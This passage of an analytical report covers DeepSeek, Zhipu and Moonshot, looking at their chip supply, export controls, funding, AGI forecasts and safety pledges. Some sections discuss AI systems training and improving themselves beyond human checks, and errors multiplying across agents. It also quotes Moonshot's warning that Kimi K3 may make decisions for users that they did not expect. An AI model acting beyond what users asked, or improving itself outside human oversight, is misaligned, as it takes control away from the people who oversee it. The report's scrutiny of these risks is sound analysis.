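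The formula gives only a rough estimate. Epoch's growth rate describes single training runs, whereas Liang seems to have meant a lab's total compute, which also covers research and serving users. Better algorithms shorten the delay because they let a follower match an old model with less compute than the original took. The two sides' compute may also grow at different rates. If American labs add chips faster than Chinese labs can buy or make them, the delay gets longer even as both improve.

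### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's software

Liang wanted Nvidia's chips above all. He said DeepSeek would receive many more machines over the following months, nearly all of them Nvidia's. He was willing to pay a premium and would gladly have spent the whole funding round on chips within half a year, but he doubted he could find enough at a reasonable price.

Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, while the big internet companies might be getting more than 100,000. Liang estimated that four Ascend 950s do the work of one current Nvidia chip, so DeepSeek's allotment was equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips, or 8 per cent of what the largest American model would require. This was not enough to train DeepSeek's next generation of models. Liang said DeepSeek was buying the chips mainly to help Huawei get its software ecosystem right.

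Software had long been the main objection to Chinese chips. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to write code for its chips, and so much AI code depends on CUDA that labs struggled to use other makers' chips. Liang thought this dependence was weakening quickly, for three reasons. AI can now write much of the code needed to build a replacement. Newer programming languages such as TileLang also let engineers rewrite CUDA's low-level routines in far less code, with a loss he put at 1 or 2 per cent of a chip's performance. And CUDA has to remain compatible with the gaming hardware from which Nvidia's AI chips developed, which no longer matters for chips that only run AI.

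He said DeepSeek had already trained a model on Nvidia's chips with almost none of Nvidia's software, and now had to repeat the process on Huawei's chips. He predicted that within a year everyone would see that the software problem was solved, but that the production problem would take longer to solve. He expected Huawei to be short of capacity from 2026 through 2028, but doubted that the shortage would last five years.

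By then the chips themselves would still be behind. Liang put the hardware gap at "four times plus two years", meaning that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that they arrive two years later. He would write off an Nvidia chip over five years but a Huawei chip over three at most, because an old Huawei chip uses too much electricity to be worth running. He would still pay two or even three times the price for a Huawei system, because the alternative was often to have none.

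This self-reliance is reluctant. Liang said that replacing Nvidia's chips would be difficult if he could buy them in a normal market, but since nobody can, everyone is forced to make Chinese chips work. He also said that Nvidia was digging its own grave, although Washington restricted the sales. His argument implies that the export controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. American critics of the controls say the same, but Liang did not ask for the controls to be removed, and he had not done so in 2024 either.

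ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* suggests that Liang has "somewhat settled into the national-champion role". It cites the phrase "historic mission", which he used in this part of the talk to describe overturning the belief that Chinese chips have poor software. The phrase presents DeepSeek's work as a service to the country's technological independence, so it meets the definition of nationalist framing more clearly than anything in the interviews.

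Liang didn't speak this way for long. One investor asked whether the Chinese people were bound to achieve better hardware, given time and money. Liang answered another part of the question and then had to ask what the rest had been. The investor repeated it, including the line about the Chinese people, and asked whether today's chips would soon be out of date. Liang replied with the depreciation periods for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

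He also said that the internet giants needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. He probably meant Nvidia chips that had reached China in breach of American export controls, but he did not say whose rules he had in mind, how many chips were involved or whether DeepSeek had bought any yet. The transcript is also error-prone, and the remark depends on the word translated as "noncompliant". That word makes sense in context, since a large listed company has more to lose from breaking the rules.

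If the obvious reading is right, DeepSeek was helping to build a domestic alternative to Nvidia while getting Nvidia's chips any way it could. These efforts are compatible, because a lab trying to catch up can use Nvidia's chips now and may benefit from Huawei's later.

### Restraint, cheap AI and the state's money

Liang called his strategy restraint (克制), which *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026) identifies as his recurring theme throughout the meeting. He argued that AI might one day account for 10 or 20 per cent of the economy, and that no company could keep that much for itself. By his reasoning, a company that aims to collect 5 per cent of the world's GDP will lose to one that is content with 1 per cent, which will lose in turn to one that wants 0.1 per cent, and so on until a company takes too little to survive.

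DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of a server in ten months. Over a working life of five years, the server would earn six times what it cost. Liang considered this return reasonable and said it was low enough to protect the company. Other firms can sell access to DeepSeek's open models, but they run them less efficiently and can't make money at DeepSeek's prices. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold return, they could undercut it. He concluded that releasing open weights would not lose the company money as long as it sought only modest returns, and he offered to help even Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce its work.

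He then applied the argument to countries. He said OpenAI had at first believed it could monopolise the market, but would face challengers from China because Chinese people are willing to take less. He expected China to become the largest producer of AI, as it had in other industries, because it has the most electricity and may one day make the most chips. He also expected Chinese AI to be cheaper and about as good for most purposes.

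This forecast is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk, because a country that is short of chips for three more years can't flood the world with cheap AI during that time. It is also hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint in 2024 that Chinese companies made money from what others had invented. Making an American invention more cheaply is a respectable business, but it is close to the role he wanted China to outgrow. He would probably reply that DeepSeek sells cheap access only as a by-product of its research. He told the investors that the company was a long way from putting commercial products first.

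The contest he describes is commercial. He spent much of the meeting comparing China and the United States but never called American success a danger, though his audience would have been receptive to patriotic language. He said that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would not last and that about half of his own staff preferred OpenAI's models. American lab leaders could take these remarks as a threat to their profits, but not to their country's security.

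Liang did not ask the state for anything either. When an investor asked whether DeepSeek could model itself on Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, he replied that Bell Labs had no need to make money, whereas DeepSeek was a company and had to survive. He added, in The Low Down's translation, "The government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally and suggests that he was assuring investors of his financial discipline.

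The state did become a shareholder when the round closed in June. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, translated a list of the main investors. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital 3 billion each. The state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion, about 2 per cent of the money raised. At the listed valuation of 367.5 billion yuan before the new investment, that bought roughly a quarter of one per cent of the company.

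This doesn't strictly contradict Liang's remark, because a fund that buys shares expects a return and is not giving money away. The stake was also far too small to give the fund control. But he told the meeting that he had carefully chosen investors whose interests matched DeepSeek's and who most wanted it to succeed. He accepted a state fund as one of them, so the remark is poor evidence that he was keeping the government at a distance.

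### AI that builds its successor

Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, the kind of reasoning R1 does before it answers, and the step for 2026 was agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. He expected the next to be continual learning. A new employee learns how a company works in a couple of months, he said, and then knows who "Wang" is when told to fetch him. A model has to be told every time who Wang is, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang admitted that nobody in the world had found a method that really worked.

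He thought that once models could learn in this way, they would be able to do everything people can, including research, and would develop their own successors. He called this stage the "singularity" and expected it to be gradual but accelerating, because each advance in AI would speed up the research leading to the next. Robots would come last, since by then AI could do most of the work of designing them.

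DeepSeek was already organising itself around this idea. Its next model was meant first to help its own staff build the one after that, and second to be useful to customers. Liang called this the fastest way to AGI.

Many safety researchers regard this stage as especially dangerous, because models could improve faster than people can test them, and a fault in one generation could pass to the next. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, and the full transcript confirms this. Liang mentions risk a few times, but he means the financial risk of buying servers or the risk that his researchers will leave, which he considers the greatest threat to the company. Nobody brings up misuse, loss of human control or tests before a release. Liang's closest remark is a short answer about hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently, which he treats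 as a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but does not prioritize.

The silence matters because the conversation went beyond prices. Investors had come to ask about their investment, and their written questions shaped part of Liang's talk. But he chose to explain at length how AI would come to build its own successors, and he did not say who would check them or what might make DeepSeek stop. He told investors several times that restraint was the core of his strategy, but he applied it to profits, products and rivalry with other companies, never to what a model should be able to do. Safety evidently had no place in his case to them for how DeepSeek should spend its money.

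That doesn't show that DeepSeek's engineers do no safety testing, which has to be judged from the company's publications and outside tests, or that Liang has no worries he keeps to himself. It also doesn't show that competition with America had crowded out safety. Liang never told the investors that DeepSeek was in too much of a hurry to take precautions. He said that if his team stayed together it would certainly reach AGI, a little sooner or a little later, and that his researchers rarely worked overtime and could spend at least half their time on whatever interested them.

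## Zhipu: a company under US sanctions that promises to catch up

Unlike Liang Wenfeng, Zhipu's leaders run a company that has been on the US Entity List since January 2025 and publicly traded since January 2026. At first they said that sanctions would not hurt the company. A year later they warned that the gap with American models might be widening, and five months after that they said that a Chinese model would soon match the best American one.

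### The Entity List and the company's reply

On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that keeps the Entity List, accused ten Chinese organisations of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research (*Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security*, 2025). The next day the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, printed the names of Zhipu and its subsidiaries.

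Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, vote on each addition. They need reasonable cause to believe that an organisation has acted against American security interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The announcement did not describe anything that Zhipu had done. Officials may have found that Zhipu had worked for the Chinese army, or only feared that the army would find the company's models useful.

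According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list. The restrictions on it also cover foreign-made goods that contain American technology.

The company replied late the same night that it strongly opposed the decision, which it said had no factual basis. It said the listing would not materially affect its business because it had mastered the core technology of large models from end to end. It called its GLM models independently developed (自主原创) and pointed to the tens of millions of people in China who used its home-grown (国产) assistant.

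Zhipu's reply used the language of self-reliance but did not mention chips. The company can design a model and write the software to train it, but it does not make the processors, and US sanctions cut off its access to American ones. Zhipu had good reason to sound calm because it was preparing to list on the stock market. Reuters later reported that it filed its first papers in mainland China that April.

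In its statement, Zhipu promised to keep taking part in global AI competition (竞争, translated as "arena" in the English version on Geopolitechs) and to keep to the highest safety standards. It had signed international safety commitments in Seoul eight months earlier. It did not ask Beijing to retaliate. The most combative line from that week, "If Huawei can do it, then so can Zhipu", came not from anyone at the company but from a WeChat blogger whom Geopolitechs quotes just above the statement.

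### Training on Chinese chips

Washington was also making it harder to build a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips. At about the same time, it blacklisted the chip designer Sophgo, the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld reported. A chip in one of Huawei's AI systems had matched one that Sophgo ordered from TSMC.

Finterra (2026), an investor newsfeed, gives the boldest account of how Zhipu coped, reporting that the company had retrained its image generator, GLM-Image, and its language model GLM-4.6 entirely on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. This report deserves little weight. Engineers can adapt a finished model to run on a new make of chip fairly quickly, but training a large model on that chip is much harder, and Finterra probably confused the two in the case of GLM-4.6. The claim about GLM-Image is more plausible, because image generators usually need less computing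 power than flagship language models. Even if it is true, it would not show that Zhipu could train its best models without American hardware.

Zhipu's own filings are vaguer. *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), a stock-exchange notice issued under the company's English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas, says that Zhipu would spend part of the money on buying or renting cloud computing and on repaying related loans. It does not say whose chips Zhipu would use. Renting is attractive to a sanctioned company because the company does not have to import the chips itself.

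Zhang Peng, the chief executive, was no more forthcoming in a long conversation with Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investors' website Xueqiu, which Geopolitechs published in translation as *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Zhang said that worries about compute had eased as Nvidia produced more chips. He was describing the whole industry and did not mention that American rules kept Zhipu from buying the chips. He did admit that Zhipu could not match the spending of the big internet groups.

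### Zhang Peng on AGI and superintelligence

In *China’s AI Dragons Must Survive ‘Involution’ to Conquer the World*, an opinion column from autumn 2025, Catherine Thorbecke found that Zhang preferred talking about model parameters to talking about geopolitics. He was slightly irritated by foreigners who attributed everything to government subsidies. He defended open models as a way to stop a few gatekeepers from monopolising the technology, but conceded that openness alone could not sustain a company.

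In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang thought the concept was too vague to put a date on. He said that exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean "surpassing humans in one or several aspects" while falling far short in many others. When journalists asked about an OpenAI report that described Zhipu as an instrument of Beijing's push to spread Chinese AI, he said the company was "flattered" but that its expansion abroad was normal business, Reuters reported.

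Zhang told Fang that AGI had been Zhipu's goal from its first day. He accepted a modest definition of AGI as AI that reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. Zhipu had divided development towards AGI into five stages: absorbing knowledge, reasoning, learning by itself, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. Zhang placed current models around the middle of the self-learning stage.

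Fang also asked what China and the United States were competing over. Zhang called it a contest between two philosophies. He said American companies concentrate capital in a few hands and try to advance the frontier, while Chinese companies want each advance to cover its costs in ordinary industries before they go on to the next. He described this as the Americans going from zero to one and China going from one to a hundred. Liang attacked a similar division of labour in 2024, but Zhang presents it as a sensible national strategy, on the condition that "we cannot lag too far behind".

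That is a mild way to talk about catching up, since it sets a limit on the gap without promising to close it. Zhang also doubted that one company would take the whole market while the technology was still changing fast. An executive who expects whichever lab reaches AGI first to win everything has a strong motive to cut corners, and Zhang, at least in these remarks, did not expect that.

### The Hong Kong listing

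Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The offer price of HK$116.20 valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). eWEEK's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $558 million and made Zhipu the first to go public among the "AI tigers", a nickname for China's leading model start-ups.

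Zhipu needed the money, having lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million. In the summary of its prospectus, it presented itself more as a growing business on the way to AGI than as a company with a national purpose. It planned to find customers in new foreign markets and set aside about 70 per cent of the proceeds for research on its models.

Zhipu also warned in the summary that it relied on other companies for computing power, and that any disruption or change in prices could hurt it. A year earlier, in its reply to Washington, the company had said it was confident because it controlled its technology from end to end. Both statements can be true, but the warning is the better guide to how exposed Zhipu thought it was, because investors can sue a company for hiding a risk from them.

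American law also limited who could buy the shares. In a notice of 19 December 2025, Knowledge Atlas ruled out sales to Americans, citing a US rule on investment abroad. That rule had taken effect in January 2025, the same month as the Entity List decision, so Washington had restricted Zhipu's access to both American technology and capital within a few weeks. When the company sold more shares in July 2026, however, it also offered them to large American institutions.

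### The AGI-Next summit of 10 January 2026

Two days after the listing, Zhipu and Tsinghua University brought rival labs together in Beijing for a summit called AGI-Next. Tang Jie, who convened it, gave a talk, as did Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, joined a panel discussion remotely. DeepSeek sent nobody. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of a 40-page Chinese transcript, so the speakers may have made remarks that don't appear in the English.

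Tang warned in his talk that "our gap might still be widening", although China had done well with open models and some people might think it had overtaken America. American labs keep most of their models closed, so a ranking of open models leaves out many of the strongest competitors. Chinese labs, he said, were competing among themselves in open source and feeling good about it.

The warning is more credible because shareholders who had owned Zhipu for only two days would have preferred not to hear it. Tang was also not alone in giving it. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that speakers at the summit called the gap with the best closed American models wide and thought it could grow. But such a warning can also help a speaker who wants more resources. Later that day, Tang said the government might be able to help by giving talented people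 more time for real innovation, and the panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, ended by calling for more capital and more chips for young researchers.

Li asked the panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what it would take for China to turn from a follower into a leader.

Yao thought the probability "quite high". Once somebody has discovered a method, he said, China reproduces it very quickly and often does it better, as it has in manufacturing and electric cars. But he said China would have to make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and build the software to go with its hardware. It would also need business customers who pay for the best tools, as many American ones do. He thought the most important obstacle was a shortage of people willing to take very risky bets. Chinese researchers prefer problems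 that somebody has already shown to be solvable, he said, and they pay too much attention to leaderboards. He praised DeepSeek for caring less about scores.

His optimism depends on AI continuing to improve through methods that everyone already knows, in which case fast and efficient engineering could well put a Chinese company in front. Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked which company was most likely to lead the next change of method, and Yao had answered OpenAI, so he seems to expect an American company to lead if progress comes from a new idea.

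Lin called the question dangerous, because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 per cent, which he considered already very optimistic. His main reason was compute. He thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China. American labs also devoted much of their compute to research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to deliver what it had promised. If his team is typical, the gap in research compute is even larger than the gap in total compute.

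The formula that related Liang's "twentieth of the compute" to a delay in years can be applied to Lin's range, which includes Liang's figure. With American compute growing fourfold a year, a tenfold shortfall means a delay of ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years, and a hundredfold shortfall about 3.3 years. Catching up is harder than keeping the delay constant. To draw level in five years, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to multiply its own by

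4 × 10^(1/5) ≈ 6.3

every year. A company with a hundredth would have to multiply it by about 10. If better engineering does not make up the difference, 20 per cent does look generous.

Lin hoped that poorer labs might make up some of the gap. Rich labs waste chips on training runs that lead nowhere, he said, while poor ones have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. He wondered whether a Chinese company could design a model and a chip together. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team had asked him whether models would still use the same basic design three years later, since a new chip took that long to develop. He had replied that he did not even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The design did last, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder. Like Yao, he thought Americans were more willing to take risks. Rich Americans had invested in early electric cars despite leaking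 roofs and fatal accidents, and he believed rich Chinese would not have done so, though he saw younger people becoming bolder.

Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave no number. He said that the internet also began in America, and that China went on to build world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected the same to happen with consumer AI, and business uses to catch up soon after. A Dr Yang Qiang is also listed among the proposed independent directors in Zhipu's December notice. If he is the same man, he was not entirely impartial.

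Tang answered last and gave no number either. He repeated that China was behind in research, especially in company labs. But he was hopeful because people born in the 1990s and 2000s were willing to take big risks, conditions for start-ups were improving, and whoever held out longest might win. He joked that his own generation was the unluckiest, because its elders had not yet retired when the young took over.

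Yang Zhilin, who was not on the panel, spoke about getting more out of limited resources and did not estimate who would lead. Moonshot had doubled what a model learns from a given amount of text by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. An improvement of this size would cancel the handicap in learning from data that Liang described in 2024, if American labs had nothing similar. Yang also argued that models need "taste", because one model's output, unlike electricity, is not interchangeable with another's.

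The speakers mostly blamed the gap on China's own cautious investors, stingy customers and risk-averse researchers. Yao treated lithography as a problem for China to solve and did not complain about the American and allied controls that keep the best machines out of the country. In the translated text, nobody calls an American lead dangerous or asks Beijing to act against American companies.

Safety was a minor topic. Yang quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's own model, about why people should keep developing AGI. According to the exchange he quoted, giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and fear must not halt progress. According to the AI-generated summary that accompanies Caixin's report, Lin stressed the need for safety education, but the abridged translation has no such passage. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua computer scientist who spoke last, discussed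 safety most fully. He asked whether machines should align with human beings at all, given that people are greedy and deceitful, and said that researchers and users needed governing more than machines did. He told company leaders that they could leave machine consciousness for later, but not alignment and governance.

### "Won't take that long"

Lee reports in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* that by June 2026 Zhipu's shares had at one point risen more than tenfold, and that the company planned to raise up to 15 billion yuan more through a second listing in Shanghai. In mid-June it released GLM-5.2, which came close to Anthropic's Opus models on Zhipu's own benchmarks.

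Anthropic had launched a stronger model, Fable 5, on 10 June. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not guarantee full compliance, so it withdrew Fable worldwide. Elon Musk, who owns a competing American lab, then predicted on X that a Chinese model of Fable's class would arrive "Probably Q1". Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026) reported the exchange, though it mistakenly gave Zhang Peng's job title to Tang.

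The first quarter of 2027 falls roughly seven to ten months after Fable's launch, so Musk was estimating the Chinese lag at about that length, and Tang was saying that it was shorter. Tang gave no date or reasons, and he did not say that Zhipu would be the company to catch up, although many readers naturally took it that way.

Tang's confident forecast and his January warning can both be right. The forecast was about matching one existing model, Fable 5, while the warning was about catching up with American labs as they continue to improve. If those labs release stronger models faster than Chinese labs can match the old ones, the gap widens even if every forecast like Tang's comes true. Still, he chose to give the warning to Chinese colleagues and the forecast in English, on a foreign platform, in the weeks when an American competitor had taken its best product off the market and Zhipu was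 preparing to raise money.

### Tang Jie's letter of July 2026

On 11 July Tang sent a letter called "The Great Wave Has Arrived" (巨浪已来). 36Kr, a Chinese business news site, published the full text and described it as internal. But Tang addressed it to everyone at Zhipu and to partners "who care about the future of artificial intelligence", so he probably expected outsiders to read it.

Tang's definition of AGI is far more demanding than Zhang Peng's. He writes that AGI is the sum of all human intelligence, and that the only proof of reaching it is original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Zhipu could announce success under Zhang's definition with a model as capable as an average person, but that model would still be far from AGI as Tang defines it.

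Tang describes three obstacles. The easiest is getting a model to plan and carry out tasks that last weeks, months or even years. His example is a model that has learned to think like a leading security expert and searches continuously for flaws in software. The second is creating fully autonomous groups of agents that work together around the clock. He once talked of companies with a single human employee and now expects companies with none. The hardest is self-improvement, in which a model writes its own code, prepares its own data and trains itself.

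Further ahead, Tang foresees machines that acquire a sense of self, then emotions, and eventually consciousness. He borrows a scenario from a Google DeepMind report in which the number of AGI systems grows tenfold a year and reaches 100 million after five years, which implies about 1,000 at the start. These copies would think very fast and share what they learned freely. Together they would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy became smarter than a human.

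To get there, Tang announced a two-year plan called Touch High (摸高), which puts research ahead of quick commercial returns. Three of its four programmes correspond to the mountains. The fourth is "extreme safety governance", which he says he most wants to stress.

Tang brings up foreign rivals in the letter's passage on self-improvement. He writes that speed matters most in the era of large models, because fast iteration opens up a gap of a whole generation. He adds that leading companies overseas are planning clusters of one or two million chips, probably so that their models can train themselves. This is the closest he or Zhang has come on record to giving foreign competition as a reason for speed. But he fears falling behind, and does not write that the world would be in danger if the foreign companies got there first.

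### What the letter promises on safety

Tang makes two fairly definite promises. Zhipu will train its models to value human ethics, social norms and the country's laws, rather than rely on safety patches added to a finished model. It will also invest on the scale of ten billion (百亿级) in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal structure. Beyond that, he promises to take part in international governance and to prevent misuse.

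Tang does not name a currency, but if he meant yuan, the sum is more than four times what Zhipu spent on all its research and development in 2024, and more than a third of what the company was raising that week by selling new shares. In the notice of that sale, Knowledge Atlas listed research, computing, acquisitions and working capital as uses for the money. It did not mention safety or interpretability, though either could come under research. Zhipu has not yet reported what it has spent, so the figure is only a stated intention.

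The letter does not specify a test that a model must pass before release, a level of ability at which Zhipu would stop, or anyone outside the company who would check its work. Tang writes that work on superintelligence and work on aligning it must advance together, but he does not say what happens if alignment falls behind. He also wants to put both human ethics and national law into a model, without saying which takes priority when they conflict.

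His other programmes make the job harder. For self-training, he wants to let systems rewrite their own code in a secure test environment, so that human engineers no longer limit how fast the systems improve. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, lists the risks: a model on a long task keeps acting after it has made a mistake, a crowd of agents can multiply the mistake, and a model that trains itself may end up with reasoning that its own developers cannot follow. The commentary presents the fourth programme as a way to restrain the other three, but the letter does not specify who would do so.

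Tang then defends open weights as a form of safety. He argues that real security comes from many people openly building and inspecting a technology, and GLM-5.2 is free for anyone to download, modify and sell. Outside inspection does have value, but a company cannot recall weights once they are public or repair every copy, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long objected. The objection applies to Tang's own example, because a model that finds software flaws as a leading expert would is useful to attackers as well as defenders. 字母榜 cites tests by the security firm Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 already rivalled Anthropic's most powerful model at detecting certain kinds of flaw.

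In a passage that bears directly on the mirror-image claim, Tang notes that a foreign company had held back the full release of its most advanced model because of the risks, and that its leader had warned that AI would reshape the global balance of power. He almost certainly means Anthropic and Amodei. Tang uses the warning to argue for caution, saying that alignment research must keep pace with the models. Elsewhere in the same letter, he treats American computing clusters as an argument for speed.

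### The share sale

Tang published his letter on Saturday 11 July, three days after early investors became free to sell their shares. On 9 July Zhipu had agreed to sell up to 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, almost 14 times the price in January, for about HK$31.4 billion. It expected to complete the sale on Monday 13 July. The company had already spent more than 93 per cent of the money it raised in January.

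*智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026), an essay that the Chinese business site Huxiu republished from a WeChat account, interprets the letter as a message to the stock market. Shares in MiniMax, another Chinese AI start-up, had collapsed that week once its early investors could sell. The essay argues that the market had begun to value MiniMax like an ordinary software company, by its revenue and customers. Zhipu's rise rested on its coding tools, but Tang hardly mentioned coding. According to the essay, he talked about AGI because he hoped investors would compare Zhipu with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose value depends on a future that nobody can yet measure.

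字母榜 offers a milder explanation. Zhipu had promised to spend the new money by the end of 2027, and Tang was telling staff and shareholders what the money was for. The two-year plan fits that deadline well.

The timing suggests that Tang had investors in mind, and he had a personal interest, because he belongs to a group of founders and associates who held about 30 per cent of the company and vote together. But the letter cannot have raised the price of the new shares, because Zhipu had fixed it two days before. Tang also had these goals before he wrote the letter. In January he said at AGI-Next that Zhipu would work on memory, continual learning and long tasks, and in May he wrote on X that long tasks were the most likely breakthrough of the year. The critics' argument best explains the letter's emphasis, and perhaps the large round number for safety.

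### Country and humanity

Tang writes that Zhipu has held from the beginning that AI must serve human well-being and "serve national strategy" (服务于国家战略). Near the end, he says he wants the company to build its road high enough to guard national security and to let humanity explore the universe. He calls this chance the greatest fortune and the heaviest responsibility of "our generation of Chinese people" (我们这一代国人). These lines fit the definition of nationalist framing more clearly than Liang's remark about a "historic mission", because Tang says his company exists to serve the state's strategy and security.

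Tang uses national language but never names the United States. He refers only to companies "overseas" and does not mention the Entity List, which would have been a natural grievance. He writes more about humanity than about China, and in his last line he promises to reach a height that belongs to all humankind. He also writes that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people or be taken back at any time under a few rules. Tang was writing a month after an order from Washington had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, so readers would have known what he meant. He is complaining about American control, but on behalf of developers everywhere.

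Knowledge Atlas used more patriotic language with investors, even in English. Its notice of the share sale described its approach as "full-stack indigenous innovation" and said it wanted to establish "a standard-bearer for China's original technology". The company's messages to foreign readers are therefore not always cosmopolitan. It did, however, adopt a more international name. According to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026), Knowledge Atlas became Z.AI Co., Ltd., and from 17 July its shares traded under the English name Z.AI and their old Chinese name.

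## Moonshot: the Kimi K3 release and the distillation accusations

In June 2026 Tang Jie said that a Chinese model of Fable 5's class "won't take that long". His former pupil Yang Zhilin nearly proved him right on 16 July, five weeks after Fable's launch, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The company admitted that the model did not quite match Fable. American officials and Chinese state media still treated the release as an event in a contest between the two countries, and within a week the White House had accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. Moonshot's executives spoke in national terms much less than either their accusers or their defenders did.

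### What Moonshot claimed for the model

Moonshot AI concedes in the second paragraph of its release note, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", and names Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At the end of the note, the company lists a "noticeable gap in user experience" among K3's limitations. It also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for a user when instructions are unclear.

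Moonshot's main boast is that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. But K3 divides most of them among 896 "experts", specialised parts of the network, and uses only 16 experts for each word it processes. If the experts hold nearly all the parameters, about 50 billion are active at a time. By that measure, which Liang Wenfeng used with his investors, K3 is an ordinary Chinese model, and its total parameter count is weak evidence of how much compute Moonshot has.

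Moonshot also estimates that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. If the leading labs' compute grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier calculation from Liang's figures, that gain equals about eight months of growth (ln 2.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.66 years). It would narrow the gap by that much only if American labs had made no similar improvements.

The benchmark results mostly support Moonshot's modest summary. According to Handy AI's newsletter article *Model Drop*, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, 2.5 points behind Fable and 5.5 behind Sol. It beat Fable on another coding test, Terminal-Bench, by 88.3 to 84.6. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, and it acknowledges that in one of them Fable hit "fallbacks" on 35 per cent of the tasks, which may have lowered Fable's score. K3 also did well in outside rankings, coming third on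 a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and first on Arena's ranking for building web pages, which relies on users' votes.

Some reporters left out Moonshot's qualifications. Gordon (2026) wrote in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that, by Moonshot's account, K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot used those words only about one narrow task, rewriting the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and ranked K3 below Sol overall.

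Moonshot does not mention China, the United States or export controls in the release note. It compares K3 with named products and does not describe the gap between them as one between countries. It also does not say which chips it used to train the model. Some of the tests ran on Nvidia's H20 chips and others on processors from an unnamed "alternative vendor". A company that wanted credit for self-reliance would probably have said more. A month earlier, for example, the food-delivery company Meituan revealed that it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gordon reports.

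### Markets and headlines

Investors reacted as they had to DeepSeek's R1, though less sharply. On 17 July TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, fell 7 per cent, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell 9 per cent. Nvidia was down 1.2 per cent by early afternoon in New York. A sell-off in chip shares had already begun, so K3 can explain only part of these losses. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) later put Nvidia's loss at almost $600 billion. That figure can't be for the fall of 17 July, because 1.2 per cent comes to $600 billion only for a company worth $50 trillion.

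The heaviest loser was Zhipu, a Chinese company whose shares fell by more than 42 per cent in two trading days, according to *唐杰杨植麟师徒对决*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Tech星球 (任, 2026). The shares closed at HK$1,107 on 17 July, about 30 per cent below the price buyers of its new shares had agreed to eight days earlier. Early investors had been free to sell since 8 July, which was already pushing the price down. Still, shareholders evidently thought that a better Chinese model threatened Zhipu, which sells coding tools to the same customers as Moonshot, far more than it threatened Nvidia.

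任 accordingly tells the story as a duel between a teacher and his pupil and spends most of the article on the two companies' finances. American coverage more often described a contest between countries. "Right now, it's a U.S. versus China question," Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software company Mozilla, said in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Some Chinese coverage also took a national view. When Moonshot released an earlier model, K2 Thinking, in November 2025, Zhang (2025), on the Chinese business site TMTPost, called it a benchmark moment for "China's AI ambitions".

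### The Shanghai conference and Xi's speech

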